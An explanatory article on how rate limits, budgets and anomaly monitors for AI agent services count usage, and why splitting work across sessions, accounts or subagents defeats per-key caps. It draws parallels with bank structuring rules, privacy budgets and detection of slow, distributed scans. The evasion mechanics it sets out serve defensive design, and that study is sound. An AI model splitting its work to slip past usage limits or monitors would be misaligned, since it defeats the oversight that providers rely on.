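# Rate limits, budgets and monitoring when AI agent work is split across sessions

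## What do rate limits, budgets and anomaly thresholds count?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor, a compiler or a web browser, and picks each step based on the results of the last. Services that run agents restrict them with rate limits, budgets and anomaly thresholds. A rate limit caps how fast an agent may send requests. A budget caps the total use of a resource, such as money, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers bill for). An anomaly threshold is the score above which a monitoring system flags activity as unusual or suspicious. All three depend on a count, so someone has to decide which activity to count together. This is easy when a task is one conversation, but large agent jobs are often split across hundreds or thousands of conversations.

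*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude Code, the coding agent of Anthropic, the AI company where Sumner works, translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. It translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows. For the translation itself, 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel, 16 in each of four copies of the code base. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each one's work. Each reviewer started with a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it) that contained the changed lines but none of the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. Anthropic put the whole job at 5.9 billion input tokens, excluding those reused from a cache, and 690 million output tokens, at a price of about $165,000.

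A session is one bounded run of interaction with a model or agent, with its own context. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini counted nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks for a job that 16 agents shared. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script opened a new session in a clean environment. The job cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

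Splitting work across sessions has legitimate uses. Thousands of files can be translated independently, a reviewer with a fresh context can catch mistakes that the author would miss, and a job in small pieces can resume after a crash. Splitting is therefore weak evidence of bad intent at best, and a rule that punished it would mostly affect people like Sumner and Carlini.

### The four parts of a limit

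A limit has four parts: the limit key, which is what the counter is attached to; the quantity counted; the window, which is the time or number of events the counter covers before it resets or old counts expire; and the action taken after a breach. In the limit "Each account may send 100 requests a minute, and further requests get an error", the key is the account, the quantity is requests, the window is a minute, and the action is returning an error.

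Other documents use different names for the same parts. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft still in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a standard way for web servers to tell clients about their limits. It uses the terms partition key, quota (measured in quota units) and time window, and defines several error messages for breaches. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, documents its rate limiting rules in *Features*. Customers choose "characteristics", a number of requests, a period, and an action with a duration. The characteristics are the limit key and can be an IP address, a cookie, a country or a technical fingerprint of the client's software, depending on what the customer pays for.

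According to dotat.at's (2026) commentary on the draft, a server typically has a small, fixed set of policies and a large, changing collection of counters, and the partition key determines where the server keeps each client's count. A rule of 100 requests a minute therefore gives each key a separate allowance of 100.

Polli and colleagues also recommend that servers build the key only from information in the request. This is sensible because a server has to decide in milliseconds, though it also limits what the key can represent. A request includes an IP address or an API key (the secret string a program uses to identify itself to a service), but not the sender's purpose or a list of their other accounts.

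### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The simplest way to count is the fixed window. The server counts requests and resets the counter to zero when the window ends. This method stores only one number per key, but it is inaccurate around the reset. In an example from Vercel, a web hosting company, the cap is 5 requests a minute, and five requests arrive at 2:00:59 and five more at 2:01:00. All ten pass within about two seconds because neither minute's counter goes above 5. The worst case is twice the cap, because a stretch of time as long as the window can overlap at most two windows.

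A sliding window removes the reset because the server always counts the requests from the most recent period, such as the last 60 seconds. An exact count requires storing the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory for a busy service. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, described an approximation that uses less memory, which Cloudflare adopted in 2017. The server keeps two numbers per key, the count for the current window and the count for the previous one, and assumes that the previous window's requests arrived evenly. Suppose the cap is 50 requests a minute, 18 requests have arrived in the 15 seconds since the current minute began, and 42 arrived in the previous minute. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the cap.

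Cloudflare's approximation worked well. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the system wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests. It let through three sources that were slightly over the threshold and blocked none that were under it. The test measured whether the count for each IP address was accurate. It did not measure whether each address represented one person, which more accurate counting could not establish.

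The token bucket works differently. (Its tokens are permits and have nothing to do with tokens of text.) Each key has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate of *r* per second. A request takes one permit, and if the bucket is empty the server refuses the request or makes it wait. From this follows a bound on the number of requests that can pass in any period of *t* seconds:

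requests ≤ *b* + *rt*

The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start, at most *rt* more arrive during the period, and every request uses one, so at most *b* + *rt* requests can pass. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, wrote the same bound into an internet standard for data traffic. With a bucket of 10 and a refill of one per second, at most 70 requests pass in a minute and at most 86,410 in a day. The burst size *b* makes up most of the limit over a second or two but very little of it over a day. A server can also require more permits for larger requests, so a bucket can limit tokens of text as well as requests.

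### Speed, totals and scores

The bound *b* + *rt* grows with *t*, so a rate limit never stops a job that is slow enough, however long it lasts. This is why providers also set budgets.

The Bun migration shows how differently a rate limit and a spending cap can restrict the same job. Averaged over 11 days, it used about 372,000 uncached input tokens and 44,000 output tokens a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's page for developers, lists limits of 500,000 and 100,000 a minute for the Claude Fable 5 models, which did much of Sumner's work, on the lowest of its three standard tiers. An outside customer on that tier could have run the job at its average speed within the rate limit, although the busiest hours might well have reached it. The same tier has a spending cap of $500 a month. The job cost $165,000 over 11 days, so at its average rate it would have reached that cap in about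 48 minutes.

Some budgets are also rate limits. A monthly spending cap is formally a fixed-window rate limit that counts money, and it has the usual weakness around the reset, because a customer can spend one month's allowance on the last day of March and another on the first of April. A budget for a single job has no reset, so it is strictly a cap on a total.

What happens when a limit is reached matters just as much. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard spend limit, which makes further requests fail. An alert can limit spending only if someone reads it. A hard limit can still be exceeded slightly, because it takes time for the system to register that a customer has reached it.

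A rate limit or budget caps a count, so apart from small measurement errors it is clear whether a customer has gone over. An anomaly threshold applies instead to a score that estimates how suspicious the activity looks, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Some provider rules combine features of both. Anthropic's "ramp limit", for example, refuses requests when an organisation's use of a model rises too sharply compared with its own recent peak, even if the organisation is still within its ordinary rate limit. Like anomaly detection, this rule compares use with normal behaviour, but it measures use by counting tokens.

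Recall and the false positive rate describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The table has invented counts for 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

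Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, but more than half of the 179 flagged sessions are harmless because harmless sessions are much more common. If a lower threshold raised recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 5%, the monitor would catch 10 more harmful sessions and its operators would have to review 396 more false alarms. A score based on volume would do especially badly, since a job like Sumner's, with 695 saved changes to the code in its busiest hour, would rank near the top.

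The rows of such a table also depend on the limit key. Here, each row is a session. If the monitor scored accounts or organisations instead, the same activity would fall into different rows, and recall could be higher or lower.

### Which limit keys providers use in 2026

Model providers mostly apply their limits to the paying customer or to a subdivision the customer has set up. OpenAI sets rate limits per organisation and per project, not per user. Google applies its Gemini API limits per project, so several API keys in one project share them. Mistral applies its limits per workspace, according to its *Usage limits*. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, does apply limits per API key.

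| Limit | Limit key | Quantity | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rate limits | organisation, and workspace if the customer wishes | requests, input tokens, output tokens | token bucket, with rates per minute |
| Anthropic, spending cap | organisation | dollars | calendar month |
| OpenAI, rate limits | organisation and project | requests, tokens, images | minute or day |
| OpenAI, hard spend limit | organisation or project | dollars | month |
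| Google, Gemini API rate limits | project | requests, tokens | minute, or day ending at midnight Pacific time |
| Mistral, spending limit | workspace | money | month |
| OpenRouter, per-key limit | API key | money | the customer's choice, for example a day |

No row in the table uses the session as its key. Anthropic's service for hosted agents limits the creation of sessions, allowing each organisation at most 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar objects. The session is the key in the caps that developers put on a single run of their own agent, and in monitors that score one conversation at a time.

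Splitting a job changes little about how its load is counted, as long as the work stays within one organisation. All 64 copies of Claude in a migration like Bun's would draw on one allowance, subagents included. This fits the providers' stated reasons for their limits, which are mainly to share capacity fairly, avoid surprise bills and prevent abuse.

A broad key can hide misuse by a single user. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models may have a million users, but the rate limiter counts them all as one organisation, so one person's misuse barely changes the total. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set a usage limit for each user over a day, week or month, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed it. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers a toolkit for adding AI to apps, also describes a "per user" limit alongside the one for the whole project. Both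 companies leave it to the developer to decide who counts as a user.

Each organisation has its own set of counters, even if the same person opened several organisations. At Anthropic, new organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which rise as the account builds up a history. The company describes these starting limits as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. They make each new account less useful to someone who opens many.

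## Why does a limit on each session fail to limit the total?

A limit on each account caps the total only if something also caps the number of accounts, and the same goes for sessions, API keys and subagents. Suppose a service keeps a separate token bucket, with its bound of *b* + *rt* requests, for each of *k* limit keys and no count across them. Adding up the *k* bounds gives

total requests ≤ *k*(*b* + *rt*)

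Someone who controls all the keys can reach this maximum, because a request on one key takes no permit from the others.

If each key allows a burst of 20 requests and refills at one request a minute, one key can make 20 + 60 = 80 requests in an hour, and fifty keys can make 4,000. Over a day, one key can make 1,460 requests and fifty can make 73,000. No key exceeds its limit, so a log of breaches would be empty.

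Lowering the limit on each key is not a practical fix. To hold fifty keys to a combined 80 requests an hour, the service would have to limit each key to 1.6 an hour, which is too few to be useful to an honest customer with a single key. The service would also have to know in advance how many keys someone will use, because a person with 100 keys could still make 160 requests an hour.

### Time, identities and subagents

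Each time a budget resets, the total it permits grows. A monthly cap of $500 permits $6,000 a year, but the provider controls the pace because the cap resets only twelve times a year. A cap on each session is weaker because the user can reset it at any time by opening a new session. Carlini's compiler job ran for nearly 2,000 sessions, so a cap of $20 a session would have permitted about $40,000, twice what the job cost.

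When a cap applies to each account, using more accounts raises the total allowance without any waiting. Five accounts have five times the hourly allowance of one, though extra accounts usually take some money or effort to get.

Subagents can also push the total past the limit within a single session if each starts with its own counter, and the total can grow much faster this way. Suppose every agent may make 100 tool calls and start four subagents, down to three levels below the first agent. That allows 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents and 8,500 calls. One more level raises the total to 341 agents and 34,100 calls.

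These factors also multiply one another. If a developer caps each agent separately, five accounts with 20 sessions each and ten agents per session can together use 1,000 times the cap. The factors that apply depend on the limit's key, meaning what the limit is counted against. Under a limit on each organisation, the total allowed rises only when organisations are added, whereas under a developer's cap on each run, it rises with every new run.

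### Harm that adds up and harm that combines

In all these cases, the total is a quantity, such as requests or money, that can be found by adding up the parts. A cap on each part fails to limit the total because nobody adds them up. The fix is to do so and limit the total, though this may be hard in practice because someone has to work out which parts belong together.

Pieces of work that are each harmless can also produce something harmful when someone combines them. For example, a company might disclose the total pay of any group of ten or more employees. One request covers a department of 20 people, and another covers the same department without its newest member. Neither total reveals anyone's salary, but the difference between them is the newest member's salary.

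The harm took two requests, so a cap low enough to prevent it would allow each person only one, which would also stop nearly every honest user. Counting across all accounts doesn't help, because the total is still two. If *h* measures harm, additive harm means *h*(A and B) = *h*(A) + *h*(B). With combined harm, *h*(A and B) can be large even when *h*(A) and *h*(B) are both zero, so a running total of the harm from each request would stay at zero.

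A numerical cap can slow down a task that requires combining very many pieces of work. If the task needs only a few pieces, the provider has to examine their contents together. A monitor that adds up each session's suspicion score would do no better than a counter if every session scores zero.

### Cash reporting in the United States

Banks have had to deal with additive splitting for decades. A US bank must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the Treasury. To apply this threshold, the bank adds up the cash moved for the same person in one business day, whichever accounts it goes into. Exceeding the threshold does not block the transaction.

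The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in a business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day therefore triggers a report, although neither deposit would do so alone.

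Whether a bank adds together cash from related businesses depends largely on what it knows about them. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for federal bank examiners, says to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. The bank combines their cash only if it finds that they do not operate separately, for example because they share staff and an address, or because one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. A bank that suspects a link and deliberately asks no questions counts as knowing about it, according to a Treasury notice attached to the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989).

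This still leaves out cash that someone spreads over several days or several banks. The 1989 bulletin, since withdrawn, told institutions that they need not build systems to track totals across days. Congress had addressed the gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime. FFIEC's *Appendix G* defines structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, to evade the reporting rules. Unlike the count, the offence therefore has no time window. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

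The purpose requirement protects people who happen to deposit similar sums. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, FFIEC tells banks to look at the customer's history rather than assume structuring. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the bank regulators, confirms that amounts near the threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to report a customer as suspicious. A bank must report when it has reason to suspect that transactions totaling $5,000 or more are an attempt to evade the rules.

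An AI provider could write a similar rule into its terms, forbidding customers to split work to get around a limit while still allowing ordinary parallel work. This would be harder to enforce than the rule on cash, because an automatic rate limiter has to act within milliseconds and has only an API key to identify the customer. Banks have to verify who is handing over the cash, and investigators can take months to establish a purpose.

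Even the bank's simple daily count is a burden. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026) describes a letter in which two congressmen put the number of currency reports in 2025 at about 21.5 million and cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The low percentage suggests that most of the paperwork concerns harmless cash, though it doesn't measure how much the rule deters people.

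The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026, unchanged since the 1970s, but it may rise. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) covers a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director for an increase, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. By September the Treasury was considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A $30,000 threshold would cut the number of reports, but it would also triple the cash each person could move through each bank each day without triggering one.

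### Privacy budgets that reset

Differential privacy is a mathematical approach to problems like the salary example. A system that uses it adds random noise to its answers, so that any answer is almost as likely with a given person's data as without it. The parameter ε (epsilon), called the privacy loss, limits the difference. If *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the probabilities of the same answer with and without that person's data, then

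|ln(*P*₁/*P*₀)| ≤ ε

An ε of 0.1 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1.11, and an ε of 1 by a factor of about 2.7. The factors multiply over several answers, so the losses, which are their logarithms, add. Ten queries at 0.1 each add up to a loss of at most 1.0. Each answer has a maximum loss that is set in advance and holds whatever someone later combines the answer with, so a budget can limit the combined harm by capping the sum. The pieces of an agent's work, such as code or research notes, don't come with a comparable figure.

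But a privacy budget limits only the losses counted against it. If a budget of ε resets every day, the total loss after *n* days can reach *n*ε.

Apple's early use of the technique shows how quickly this grows. In 2016 the company began collecting data about how people used features such as emoji, with noise added on the device before anything was sent. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, studied the code and configuration files and ran experiments to find out how Apple managed the budget. These were the settings for the four kinds of data that Apple had first announced:

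| Data | Loss per item | New items permitted a day | Permitted daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The privacy loss for each item was modest, but the permitted total was 16 a day, and *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) gives about 1.1 as the value that ε should typically not exceed. Because the budget renewed daily, the permitted loss grew by 16 for each day since the user had opted in, reaching 5,840 after a year. The actual maximum was 14 a day on iPhones and 6 on Macs, because the links feature did not yet seem to work on Macs.

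Apple's unused budget also carried over, as in a token bucket with no maximum size. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a user types no emoji for 20 days, then types 20 of them in ten languages, and the device sends all 20 within two days.

These totals are upper bounds, and they matter most if someone can tell which reports came from the same device. Apple said it sent no user or device identifiers with the reports. Tang and colleagues left open how much protection that gives. If it does help, it is because the recipient cannot link reports from the same device, just as a rate limiter cannot add up a user's requests when it cannot link the accounts they are split across.

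The same researchers found that Apple's permitted daily privacy loss rose by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11, the next iPhone system. In 2023, *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* still described Apple as considering the loss for each daily submission, with no lifetime total after which collection would stop.

Other papers paid more attention to how privacy loss builds up over time. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) compared the daily and monthly losses of several deployed systems. It noted that Google and Microsoft had used memoization, which reuses an earlier noisy answer so that collecting the same fact repeatedly does not average out the noise. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) described a system in which the device checks the remaining budget before it answers a query. A limit on the number of reports bounds the total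 loss for each analysis, and a further limit can bound it for each kind of data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) judged that the total loss in Apple's first deployment had passed any meaningful guarantee after a few days. It argued that what a budget includes and how long the guarantee lasts matter more than the exact number.

### What one global cap costs

A cap works only at the level where someone keeps the total. The banks' count covers one person at one bank on one day, and Apple's covered one device on one day. Services could keep a single total for everyone, but that also has drawbacks.

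If the fifty keys in the earlier example belonged to fifty honest customers, a shared cap of 80 requests an hour would leave them 1.6 each, and a customer who sent 80 in the first minute would lock out the other 49. A larger shared cap with individual caps inside it helps only partly. If the service allows 2,000 requests an hour in total and 80 per key, 25 keys at full use exhaust the total. The shared cap stops someone with many identities from exceeding the intended total, but it also lets them deny service to everyone else by using it up.

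A cap on each customer's total across sessions avoids this problem but still stops honest heavy users. A cap low enough to catch most misuse would have stopped a job like Sumner's translation of Bun before it finished. Banks have a similar problem with shops that take in a lot of cash. The reporting rules let banks exempt commercial customers who meet certain criteria, but someone has to check who qualifies.

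The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has had to choose between separate and shared budgets for Attribution, a planned browser feature that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases without tracking individual people. The design gave each advertiser its own privacy budget for each period of a device's data, such as a week. The standard already acknowledged that privacy losses add up if advertisers share their results, but *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the privacy guarantee can fail even if they don't. For example, a news site might show an ad for either shoes or hats, depending on bids that both sellers based on earlier measurements. What the user sees and buys next then depends on both sellers' past results, so one seller can learn more than its own budget permits. In the worst case, the guarantee weakens in proportion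 to the number of advertisers.

Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend one budget per device across all advertisers. But any website can use the feature, so an attacker could register many cheap domains and use up the shared budget. The browser would then send honest advertisers empty reports. The editors of the standard had considered this problem serious enough to hold up its next stage of review.

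The solution ties the shared budget to user actions. Showing an ad creates a potential privacy loss, which becomes actual when the user makes a purchase or takes a similar action on a seller's site. The browser sets quotas for both the sites that show ads and the sellers' sites, and limits how many sites' quotas a single user action can activate. An attacker with a thousand domains therefore gains little unless real people click through them. The draft standard has adopted this method.

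Tying quotas to user actions works for browser advertising because honest ads depend on those actions, which the browser can observe and an attacker cannot easily produce. An AI provider would need to tie its quotas to something else that attackers cannot easily produce. User actions would not work, because one instruction from an honest customer can set off thousands of requests.

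## What did network defenders learn from slow, distributed attacks?

Network defenders had to deal with split-up attacks long before AI agents existed. An attacker who wants to break into an organisation's computers often begins with a port scan, trying to connect to many addresses to find which ones run a vulnerable service. Honest visitors usually contact only a few machines, so early detectors counted how many different addresses each outside computer contacted within a fixed window. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) reviewed several of these detectors. The Network Security Monitor flagged any computer that contacted more than 15 addresses within its window. Snort, a free detection program, flagged any that contacted 5 addresses within 60 seconds.

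A slow scan can evade such a window. At one address a minute, a scan covers 1,440 addresses in a day, and Snort's count never exceeds two. A longer window or a lower threshold would catch more scans but also flag more harmless computers that contact many machines, such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines. Snort already had this problem. When Jung and colleagues tested it on a day of traffic at one laboratory, 57 of the 148 computers it flagged were harmless.

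### The Threshold Random Walk

Jung and colleagues looked at whether connection attempts succeeded, which they considered better evidence of scanning than the number of contacts. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, and at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of their two test sites, fewer than one address in twenty had an active machine. Most of a scanner's attempts therefore fail. Honest visitors usually have the address from a link or a name lookup, so most of their attempts succeed.

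Their method, the Threshold Random Walk, compares two hypotheses about each outside computer: that it is harmless, and that it is a scanner. It assumes that a harmless computer's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. For each computer, the detector keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcomes so far if the computer is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. Each first attempt to reach a new address then changes it:

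- A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, because failures are four times as likely from a scanner.
- A success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The detector flags the computer when the ratio reaches an upper bound and clears it when the ratio falls to a lower bound. Between the bounds, it waits for more evidence. The bounds come from the error rates that the operator will accept. If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the desired recall, the upper bound is β/α and the lower bound is (1 − β)/(1 − α). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, these are 99 and 1/99. Here is a short invented sequence:

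| Attempt | Outcome | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 4 |
| 2 | failure | 16 |
| 3 | success | 4 |
| 4 | failure | 16 |
| 5 | failure | 64 |
| 6 | failure | 256 |

The ratio passes 99 on the sixth attempt, and the detector flags the computer. With these settings, the detector flags a computer once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it once its successes outnumber its failures by four. The method is named for this movement up and down between two thresholds.

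The upper bound limits false positives because any sequence of outcomes that ends in a flag is at least 99 times as probable from a scanner as from a harmless computer. Adding the probabilities of all such sequences shows that a scanner is at least 99 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless computer. The chance of flagging a scanner cannot exceed 1, so the chance of flagging a harmless computer cannot exceed 1/99, or about 1%. This holds if the assumed success rates are right and one attempt's outcome doesn't affect the next.

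The expected number of attempts before a scanner is caught also follows from the settings. On a logarithmic scale, a failure adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the running total and a success subtracts the same amount. A scanner that fails 80% of the time therefore raises the total by an average of 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 per attempt. The test ends at ln 99 with probability 0.99 and at −ln 99 otherwise, so the average final total is 4.50. Dividing 4.50 by 0.83 gives about 5.4 attempts, ignoring any overshoot of the bound on the last step.

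This calculation does not use the time between attempts, so a scanner that waits an hour moves the ratio exactly as far as one that waits a second, as long as the detector keeps a record of the earlier attempts. That record takes up memory, because the detector has to store the addresses that each outside computer has contacted. Jung and colleagues warned that an attacker could fill a limited memory with traffic from forged sources and then scan unnoticed.

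They compared the method with Snort and with Bro, the detector that both sites already used. At these sites, Bro flagged a computer after 20 different addresses, and for the most common services it counted only failed connections. These are the results for one day at the Berkeley laboratory, leaving out known worms:

| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners flagged, of 813 | 780 | 121 | 91 |
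| Harmless computers flagged, of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses contacted before the flag | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The 96% recall needs some caution because nobody knew for certain which computers were scanners. Jung and colleagues labelled 692 of the 813 as scanners themselves, because at least 80% of the addresses each one tried did not respond. The Threshold Random Walk also looks for failed connections, and they called their own argument "nearly circular". Bro had independently flagged the other 121 as scanners. The Threshold Random Walk caught all of these after 4.0 addresses on average, compared with 21.4 for Bro, so the gain in speed is well supported.

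The detector still kept a separate ratio for each outside computer. Three failures bring the ratio only to 64, so a computer that contacts just three addresses cannot reach the bound, and the evaluation left such computers out. If many computers share a scan and each tries only a couple of addresses, every ratio stays below the bound. Jung and colleagues excluded distributed scans from the scope of their work, but they suggested that a later step might combine many weak signals.

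### Password guessing from thousands of machines

By 2008, attackers were spreading work this way to guess passwords for SSH (Secure Shell), the standard way to log in to a server remotely. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, reported on a server that received 216 login attempts from 138 addresses in 32 hours. The rate peaked at only 20 attempts an hour. Common tools for blocking password guessers counted failures from each address, but few of these addresses made more than one or two attempts.

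A university then sent in its logs, with 600 attempts from 184 addresses over about the same period. The two lists had 98 addresses in common. Neither site could have learned much from a single failed login, but when an address fails in the same way at two unrelated sites, the cause is unlikely to be a typing mistake.

Hansteen (2013) described the same kind of attack at greater length in *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned*. His usual firewall rule blocked any address that opened more than 15 connections in 5 seconds. In November 2008 he noticed failed logins about three minutes apart, nearly all from different addresses, trying user names in alphabetical order. He noticed the pattern only because almost nobody else logged in to that server. He spent days adjusting the rule and concluded that no setting would catch the attempts without also blocking legitimate users.

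Hansteen recorded eight waves up to 2012, and none of the guesses at his site succeeded. The largest wave ran from October 2009 to January 2010, with 44,513 attempts from 4,158 machines. The server received a guess about every three minutes for 12 weeks, but each machine made only about 10 attempts.

### Counting failures across a whole site

In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson instead looked first for times when the site as a whole had too many failed logins, and only then for the machines responsible. They used Hansteen's records for comparison, though they called his machines honeypots (decoy servers), while he describes a lightly used working server. Their main data were the Berkeley laboratory's logs from 2005 to 2012, which covered 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users.

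They first removed the easy cases, which were machines that failed to log in to one server at least 20 times within an hour without ever succeeding. That left about 500 password logins a day. They divided these into consecutive batches of 100 attempts and counted the failures in each batch, regardless of who made them.

Grouping login attempts into batches of a fixed size, rather than by fixed periods, makes the failure counts comparable. Two failures in 4 attempts are the same proportion as 25 in 50, but they are much weaker evidence of an attack, because two people mistyping their passwords could cause them. Fixed-size batches also fill faster during a heavy attack, so the detector reacts sooner.

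The next step was to describe how often honest people fail to log in. The simplest model is the binomial distribution, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. It fitted badly because the real counts varied more than it predicted. Some people are worse at remembering passwords than others, and someone who has forgotten a password will probably fail several times in a row.

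Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution. In this model the failure probability *p* varies from batch to batch according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the number of failures is then binomial with that *p*. If *a* and *b* set the shape of the beta distribution and B is the beta function, the probability of *y* failures in *n* attempts is

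P(*y*) = C(*n*, *y*) × B(*y* + *a*, *n* − *y* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* attempts out of *n*. Fitted to the logs from 2005 to 2008, the model had a mean of 7 failures per batch and a standard deviation of 4.24. A binomial distribution with the same mean has a standard deviation of only 2.55. A detector built on it would treat many ordinary bad days as attacks.

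### Finding the change with CUSUM

A slow attack may add only a few failures to each batch, so that no single batch looks remarkable. Javed and Paxson used CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a test that adds up small excesses over time. If *Y*ₙ is the number of failures in batch *n*, μ the normal mean and *k* a margin, the running score is

*S*₀ = 0, *S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *Y*ₙ − μ − *k*)

and the alarm goes off when *S*ₙ rises above a threshold *H*. They wanted to detect an average increase of 10 failures per batch and set *k* to half of that, a common rule of thumb. With μ = 7 and *k* = 5, the score changes by the number of failures minus 12. It tends to fall by 5 a batch in normal times and to rise by 5 during an attack of the target size. In this invented example with *H* = 20, the attack begins in batch 4:

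| Batch | Failures | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | +5 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | +7 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | +3 | 15 |
| 7 | 18 | +6 | 21 |

Without its floor at zero, the CUSUM score would fall far below zero during a quiet year, and an attack would have to make up the difference before the alarm went off. The Threshold Random Walk has no such floor, and it stops monitoring a computer once it has cleared it. It therefore suits a single decision about a new computer. CUSUM is a better fit for a site that has to watch for a change at any time.

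The choice of *H* trades speed against false alarms. Javed and Paxson calculated both from the beta-binomial model:

| *H* | Average batches between false alarms | Average batches to detect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

At about five batches a day, *H* = 10 means a false alarm roughly every month. They chose *H* = 20 and expected 16 false alarms in eight years. That figure appears to be a slip, because one false alarm every 3,720 batches is one about every two years, or four in eight years. When they ran the detector on logs from which they had removed the likely attackers, it raised 12 alarms. The excess may arise because honest failures cluster over several days, whereas the calculation treats each batch as independent of the last.

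This design limits an undetected attacker to an estimated average of about 45 guesses a day across the whole site. That limit holds however many machines the attacker uses, and defenders don't need to work out which machines belong together. Under the rule of 20 failures an hour, by contrast, each machine could make 19 failed guesses an hour on one server, so 4,158 machines could make about 79,000 an hour.

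### Finding the participants

An alarm shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Javed and Paxson estimated when each attack began by subtracting the average detection delay from the time of the alarm. To see whether several machines were involved, they removed the one with the most failures and reran the test. In about three quarters of cases the alarm disappeared, which meant one machine had caused it, and they set those cases aside.

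For the rest, they first removed honest users. They treated failed logins as mistakes if someone had previously logged in from the same machine under the same user name, because a person who already knows a password doesn't need to guess it. They also excused failures where the user name differed by one character from one that had worked from that machine. On a typical day with an attack, the first rule cleared about 100 pairs of machine and user name, and the second cleared fewer than two.

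They then looked for what they called "coordination glue" among the remaining machines, usually a shared set of target servers or user names. They drew a graph linking each outside machine to the servers or names it had tried, and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest of the graph. They did much of this by hand, which was practical because there were so few alarms to examine.

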